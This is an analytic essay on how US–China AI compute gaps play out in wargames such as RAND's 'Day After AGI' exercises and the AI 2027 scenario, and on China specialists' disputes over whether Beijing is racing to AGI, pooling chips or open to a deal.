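In the "Optimal China" game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres containing much of the world's compute. Taiwan then became more important, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the world's remaining compute.

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* shows how large this effect could be. He expected the world to make 60 million H100e in 2027, or 5 million a month, and to have 100 million by the end of the year. A month's production would then be 5% of the stock, but 20% of what remained if missiles destroyed three-quarters of the chips.

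A country with few chips might therefore gain more from striking data centres if it could also stop or seize Taiwan's output. Otherwise the other side could rebuild, although replacing the lost 75 million H100e at 5 million a month would take 15 months. That is longer than the whole game, so even a temporary setback could decide who reached superintelligence first.

The player pointed out that the same thing could happen without a war. If a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip, existing stocks would lose much of their value and new production would matter more. America's access to the factories would then protect it more than its present lead in chips.

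### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND calls its two-hour exercises "Day After AGI". RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 sessions over about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per session. The stated aim was to prepare for crises, not predict them. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now gives the total on its web page as hundreds of simulations.

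Two Moonshots is the exercise most closely related to the compute gap. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it after six sessions. Players advise the American president through a simulated National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

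Players had to judge whether either claim was believable. Chip counts would help them judge the Chinese claim. If half of the $200 billion went on chips at $25,000 per H100e, near the top of the H100 prices Aschenbrenner used, it would buy 4 million H100e, or about 2.5 million if export controls made Chinese compute 60% more expensive, as the AI Futures Project estimates. Adding 2.5 million would nearly double the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk thinks China could use at the end of 2025.

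But Huawei is expected to produce only 880,000 H100e in 2026, and at that rate it would need almost three years to fill the order. China would have to import or smuggle the rest, or pool chips that its companies already had. A $200 billion budget is therefore weak evidence that China could reach AGI in 12 months, though a sudden directive to pool existing chips would be more worrying.

Predd and colleagues report that players debated what was holding AI companies back and often recommended investment and looser energy regulation. Some also wanted to give companies access to sensitive or even classified government data. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it required bypassing normal government procedures.

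The players also disagreed about what to do with an American advantage. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had the same scenario, so the disagreement came from the players' beliefs about AI. The committee in *AI 2027* similarly splits 6–4 over the same evidence.

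Two Moonshots can't show whether China would launch such a programme, because the launch is part of the script. Likewise, the Societal Warfare games can't show whether China would target data centres, because that is also scripted. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers seven sessions of these games, held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China uses an online influence campaign to exploit American anger about AI, including fears about jobs and safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

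Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond. They found it hard to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks apart, and ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses seemed too weak. State and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

If officials can't tell a Chinese operation from American protesters, they may respond too late or blame the wrong people. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence proposal, which relies on governments agreeing in advance on the response to each kind of attack. Such sabotage also lets a weaker country reduce its rival's compute without an obvious missile attack, although sabotaging a few sites would reduce national totals much less than the strikes in the AI Futures game.

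### Breakwater and Tsunami

RAND's Breakwater game focuses more directly on whether the United States or China would attack the other's AI industry. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says a competitor might use hacking, military force or other means beyond normal peacetime policy to gain a lead or to stop its rival from reaching AGI first. The game explores when countries would take such steps, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they accept, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable.

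Beliefs about when AGI will arrive matter a great deal for a country with fewer chips. If Beijing thinks AGI is ten years away, it can spend the time building factories. If it thinks AGI is nine months away, which is too soon for Huawei to produce enough chips to change the balance, its options are theft, sabotage, a deal or accepting defeat. The same compute gap could therefore be fairly stable in the first case and dangerous in the second. Organisers could test this by giving teams playing China the same chips but different intelligence reports about when AGI will arrive.

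RAND presents the findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of a new game. They may suggest what would make an attack more likely, but they can't establish how likely one is.

An earlier game, Tsunami, covers what happens as countries develop AGI and start using it. Players face the choices of national leaders who must fit AGI into their societies during economic, military and cultural upheaval, according to RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025). The game is therefore more relevant to Ding's argument about slow adoption than to the race to build AGI first.

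### What the games can show

A game can reveal a move that its organisers hadn't considered, and anyone can then check whether the move makes sense. In the Taiwan example, destroying existing chips would make new ones more valuable, whether or not the players who fired the missiles behaved realistically.

The result of a single game is much weaker evidence. Even if a worried and competent China would get a good outcome in nine out of ten such games, the game the player described could have been the tenth. It also differed from the Plan A game in more than the balance of power, because the AI player draws new goals for each game. The AI may have been more dangerous in one than in the other.

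In the online magazine War on the Rocks, Dustin League and William Dawson write that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control games and hadn't properly accounted for error and bias. A game's players, judges and structure all affect what happens. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) also describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. AI players make it cheaper to repeat a game, but their decisions may not resemble those of real governments.

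Who plays China also matters. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a Sino-American crisis simulation that he helped organise. The American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing for combat. Beijing might similarly misread an American pause in AI, for example as cover for a secret project. If Americans who know each other play both governments, they may understand each other too well to make such a mistake.

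Another problem is that the exercises share assumptions. The AI Futures Project used its games to write *AI 2027*, and the leading company in the later game starts with 20% of compute, the same share as OpenBrain in the scenario. If the Chinese side then loses because it has too few chips, that result follows from the assumption and isn't additional evidence that China would lose in reality. RAND is a different organisation, but its exercises aren't fully independent of the same ideas. It lists Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk, among the supporters of its AGI exercises, and says that donors have no influence over its findings.

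Organisers could learn more by varying the starting shares. With the leading American project at 20% of the world's compute, they could give a fully pooled Chinese project 5%, 10% or 15%, making the ratio 4 to 1, 2 to 1 or 1.3 to 1. If China usually did badly at 4 to 1 but got a deal at 1.3 to 1, the compute gap would probably explain the results. If it did just as badly at 1.3 to 1, the organisers should look at the nine-month deadline or the players' beliefs about risk.

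## What China specialists dispute

Americans and Europeans wrote most of the scenarios and played most of the games, so the Chinese government's decisions in them are largely outsiders' guesses. In *AI 2027*, China's leader commits the country to the race in mid-2026, one company gets nearly all the chips, and Chinese spies steal an American model. People who study China or have worked there dispute much of this, though they also disagree with each other.

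### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from April 2025, presents a debate between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a sceptic, and judges that the sceptic wins. The believer has some good evidence. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. But the term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a couple of months later the party newspaper People's Daily explained it in this second sense, as AI that can do several tasks instead of one.

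The industry ministry then included "AGI" in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. Its projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, so each centre would hold about a thousandth of that year's supply.

Beijing's main AI policy is now "AI+", which aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, transport and government. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027. Rhodium Group calls such targets vague, but they clearly concern adoption. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* describes large-scale adoption as the main difference between China's path and those of Europe and the United States. The technology specialist Kyle Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" on the Brookings Institution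 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, 2026).

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader keeps its advantage indefinitely, but he doubts that China is acting on that idea.

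Much of the talk about racing is American. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Transformer, drawing on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Such talk helps explain why Washington believes in a race, but it isn't direct evidence of what Beijing intends.

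The United States has previously raced against rivals that weren't racing. Nazi Germany decided against its own Manhattan Project in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided in 1958 against the big missile build-up that Washington feared. But a government that isn't racing today may start once it sees what the other side has. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later.

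Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than the government is. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI his company's ultimate goal. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, another leading developer, held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. Speakers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent took part, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). In July, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company was still pursuing AGI. Rhodium Group says China hasn't abandoned the race for the best models.

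Chinese AI budgets were much smaller than Chinese ambitions, at least in early 2025. Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for data centres and other infrastructure, or about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each spent between $53 billion and $78 billion in 2024. The Bank of China announced $140 billion over five years, but that money was for everything from chips to robots and new materials.

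R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared on the same podcast as Chan, thinks the race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America, where he sees it more as a justification for policies. Rendall and colleagues, who cite events as late as September 2026, still find that China isn't obviously talking or behaving in public as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. That seems right about the government, but less clearly so about companies whose founders name AGI as their goal.

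### Who would have to give up their chips

The Chinese government would have to take chips from their current users to pool them as it does in *AI 2027*. ChinaTalk's sceptic argues that China had enough chips in early 2025 for several 100,000-chip clusters, but that they sat in small data centres, many of them underused. Beijing's city government and the provinces of Anhui and Guangdong had each announced AGI initiatives with their own pools of compute and data. These local pools could make it harder to pool chips nationally, because each local government would have a project to defend.

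China's AI companies also compete fiercely. Alvin Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and now works with the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. His *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes companies with quite different customers. Zhipu gets over 60% of its revenue from systems on clients' premises, while MiniMax gets about 70% from sales abroad. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users. The government would badly damage these companies' businesses if it gave their chips to DeepCent.

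Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that Tang Jie has asked the government for less pressure on start-ups and fairer competition between large and small companies. He also told founders not to wait for perfect conditions.

China's record with large state initiatives is mixed. Harithas writes in a CSIS paper that Beijing transferred work from 15 other state bodies to its science ministry in 2018, which overloaded the ministry with administrative work, and then took much of the transferred work away in 2023. An earlier AI "megaproject" cost about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk.

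The "two bombs, one satellite" campaign went much better and gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and, in 1970, a satellite. Xi Jinping praises that kind of mobilisation in general terms, but in early 2025 ChinaTalk found no sign that he had applied it to AGI. The weapons campaign also didn't have to take its main input from a large commercial industry.

Harithas's best evidence for pooling is the National Unified Computing Power Network, with a target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025 and 60% of the capacity in national hubs. He compares the network to an electricity grid, but a grid lets many customers draw on many power stations. A network like that could help a small company in Shenzhen rent idle chips in Inner Mongolia, which is nearly the opposite of giving one laboratory the whole supply.

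The network's target is also small compared with the compute *AI 2027* requires. If the target counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 300,000 H100e. The scenario's zone at Tianwan would need about 1.9 million H100e by early 2027, six times as much. Harithas calculates that five American companies had about 30 times the target at the end of 2024, but he counts each H100 at four times its ordinary 16-bit speed. On the same basis as the 300,000 figure, they had about seven times the target.

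Beijing may still be able to pool the chips. Graylin concedes that the state can direct private companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, and says it has already pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Beijing has also stopped companies from taking Nvidia chips they wanted. Since 2023 a single party commission has overseen science and technology. Its head, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads the group that directs semiconductor funding, so he could coordinate much of a national project. But Ding has also said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition".

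Partial pooling seems more likely than the near-total pooling in *AI 2027*. The Chinese government could reserve most new chips for a national project and let companies keep the ones they have. If China had 10% of the world's compute and pooled half of it, the earlier figures imply that the leading American project would have three to four times as much compute as the Chinese one, instead of twice as much.

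### Whether chips would decide the outcome

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks Washington's focus on compute was a mistake from the start. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces that focus to AI safety researchers who wanted to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and says the target shifted to China around 2021 and 2022. He argues that the resulting controls have disrupted the chip industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, pushed Huawei to rebuild its supply chain at home, and blocked cooperation on safety.

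Triolo also says that China's best models come from civilian companies with few or no links to the armed forces. This is a fair objection to treating every Chinese laboratory as military, but it is weaker for a future crisis, since Graylin accepts that the state could redirect those companies. Triolo mostly argues about whether chip controls do more good than harm. The controls could be bad policy even if chips matter as much as the scenarios assume.

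Graylin disputes the idea of a decisive advantage. He says the AI race has no finish line, and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. By his account, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington tightened its controls. In April 2026, Chinese models were four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

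His figure of two or three months is well below Epoch AI's average of seven. Epoch's average goes back to 2023, so it could obscure a recent narrowing of the gap, but neither figure covers the in-house models that matter most in *AI 2027*. OpenRouter's ranking also partly reflects price, because Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as US ones.

Graylin's military argument, which is more original, is that slow security approval could cancel out an American lead in models. An American model can need more than 12 months to get approved, and he cites reports that American forces planned recent operations in Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If America is seven months ahead but takes 12 months to approve a new model, and China can approve an equally good one in four months, Chinese forces get it a month earlier. But the US government could speed up approvals in an emergency, and AI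 research doesn't have to wait for approval.

He also compares the situation to a *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a hare alone. In his version, America chases superintelligence by itself and may end up with nothing, while China collects smaller gains from ordinary AI. The comparison assumes that America can't build superintelligence alone, which is the point in dispute. OpenBrain builds it without China's help, and if that is possible, the situation is not a stag hunt.

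Other specialists think the chip shortage is a serious problem for China. Chan told Hass that the controls limit Chinese labs' compute and slow their progress. China's leading developers have repeatedly said the same, according to Rhodium Group. This evidence makes it hard to argue that chips don't matter. Graylin is more convincing when he argues, as Jeffrey Ding does, that adoption could matter more than having the best model.

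Harithas, unlike Triolo, agrees that compute is central but expects China to find ways round the shortage. The Chinese planner he imagines would pool chips and hide what the country has. Aluminium smelters and industrial parks near the Three Gorges Dam could disguise a large cluster's electricity use, and Washington might learn of a breakthrough one or two years late. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only about 18 months after China decides to race, so the race could be over before Washington found out.

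Even a smelter would do little to hide a zone like Tianwan. If Tianwan's chips used power at the same rate as those at Huawei's Horinger site, they would need about 4 gigawatts in early 2027, more than a sixth of the Three Gorges Dam's capacity. Harithas's argument is also hard to test, because a lack of visible pooling could mean either that China is hiding its chips or that it isn't pooling them.

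The planner would also look for another technical route. Harithas points out that BYD became a leader in electric cars without first mastering petrol engines. He suggests new chip materials, chips modelled on the brain, and algorithms that need less compute. Huawei was reportedly aiming for large-scale production with its own extreme-ultraviolet machines by 2027.

New materials and machines could change the balance in the 2030s but would probably come too late for a race in 2027. Better algorithms could arrive sooner, but China's laboratories usually publish their methods. Unless China kept the algorithms secret, they would also help America, which has more chips to run them on.

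### Theft, Taiwan and a deal

The specialists' evidence does little to weaken the assumption that China would steal a model. ChinaTalk deliberately leaves espionage out of its debate. Graylin disputes the claim that most Chinese progress comes from theft or distillation, pointing out that researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers. He is probably right, but the scenario requires only one successful theft by an intelligence agency. A government could want a rival's best model, especially one that can hack, even if it weren't racing to AGI.

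Triolo is at least as worried about Taiwan as the scenario writers. In The Cairo Review, he warns that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might take action against the island that it wouldn't otherwise consider. He blames Washington's policy for that danger, but his warning also assumes Beijing would come to see AGI as decisive, much as it does in *AI 2027*. He agrees with a criticism that the scenario's leaders are "extremely cavalier" about the strategic balance. He also thinks a mistaken belief that the other side is ahead could matter more than the real gap.

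Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would start a war to stop the other. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's project, and both countries have nuclear weapons. These reasons get weaker if an intelligence explosion is clearly under way. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba.

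The specialists generally think Beijing would be willing to negotiate. This challenges Aschenbrenner's view that a treaty would be too easy to break more than it challenges *AI 2027*, in which China repeatedly asks for a deal. Graylin says the two governments can observe each other's actions and will deal with each other many times, so each has a reason to build trust. Triolo attended a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China presented a network of organisations working on AI safety. Since then, Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold talks on advanced AI.

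China has also been willing to delay its own companies. In 2023 Baidu had to wait months for regulatory approval before releasing its ERNIE chatbot to the general public. But a government that delays a chatbot to control its answers might not pause a secret research project for fear of losing control of it. Rhodium Group expects fear of AI-driven hacking to push both governments towards common rules, but also to increase American demands for tighter controls, which could lead Beijing to retaliate by restricting critical materials.

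### How Chinese readers received *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* drew a quick but mostly small response in Chinese. The table covers nine items from 4 to 7 April 2025, just after the scenario came out.

| Where it appeared | Known audience | US–China race |
|---|---|---|
| **Sina Finance and The Paper**, news article | Unknown | Left out |
| **Zhihu**, forum thread | 155,480 views | Widely discussed |
| **Bilibili**, video summary | 105 views | Mostly kept |
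| **Bilibili**, podcast excerpt | 844 views | Left out |
| **Weibo**, post | Unknown | Brief mention |
| **WordPress**, personal blog | Unknown | Kept |
| **Juejin**, post | 24 views | Kept |
| **Tencent News**, blog post | One like | Left out, apart from a joke |
| **Yumiok**, blog post | Unknown | Left out |

The article on Sina Finance and The Paper gave a timeline with every reference to China removed. The Bilibili excerpt, taken from a long podcast interview with two of the scenario's writers, stopped before the section on the race with China. The Juejin post kept the model theft and Taiwan but called the whole scenario science fiction. The WordPress blogger discussed the race openly but called China "East Big". The Tencent News writer listed China's awakening in mid-2026 and joked that it had already happened.

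Many Zhihu users complained that the scenario was biased against China. Some thought it was meant to influence American policy, and a few wanted Beijing to take a harder line on the United States or Taiwan. One user took it more seriously because of Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. Some dismissed it as half science fiction. Western critics share that complaint, and Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the scenario "speculative science fiction".

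Nine items can't show what the Chinese public thinks, let alone what the Politburo thinks. They aren't fully independent either, since several wrongly describe the 71-page scenario as 76 pages long, probably because the writers copied each other. The missing passages do suggest that some writers or editors thought the race was too sensitive to mention. Outsiders can't tell whether they were protecting their own accounts or following instructions.

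The scenario's website was also available in China without special software, even though one ending has protesters overthrowing the Chinese government. That could mean officials didn't see AGI as a security matter. But so few people were reading about it that censors may not have bothered to block the site.

### What would show that Beijing had changed its mind

One possible reply is that *AI 2027* requires China's leader to change his mind only once the technology is plainly powerful, so Beijing need not have been racing in 2025. Most of ChinaTalk's evidence predates that point, and ChinaTalk warned that its conclusion might not last. Governments can change course quickly, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima.

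This reply can be tested only if it gives a date by which China should change course. In the scenario, that happens about 15 months after the story begins. Real progress in 2025 ran at about 65–75% of the predicted pace, and at that rate the change should come between December 2026 and March 2027. If the forecasters' November estimate is right and AI research is now ahead of the scenario's schedule, the change should already have happened.

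There is little public sign that Beijing expects the best AI model to bring lasting dominance. Chinese laboratories were still publishing the weights of strong models in the summer of 2026, and Beijing decided to keep out most of Nvidia's H200s. Both policies would be odd for a government that expected such dominance. However, Beijing may not know how fast American companies are moving, because much of the evidence comes from inside those companies.

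ChinaTalk would treat a rapid centralization of resources, combined with a change of tone in public statements, as a sign that China had started racing. Other possible signs are that leading researchers stop publishing, companies stop releasing weights, and censors begin to block foreign forecasts about AGI consistently. Each of these could have another explanation. Rhodium Group, for instance, expects Beijing to regulate its most advanced models because of the hacking danger, which would also make Chinese AI more secretive.

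A fair test of *AI 2027*'s account of Beijing would begin when an American company publicly showed that AI was doing most of its research. The scenario has Beijing pooling its chips within about a year. Its account would look wrong if, a year after such a demonstration, Chinese companies still controlled their own chips and state money was still going mainly to AI adoption.

American officials might not be able to wait that long, but they could start the race by acting too early. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and warn that China may feel compelled to race if it concludes that America is already racing.
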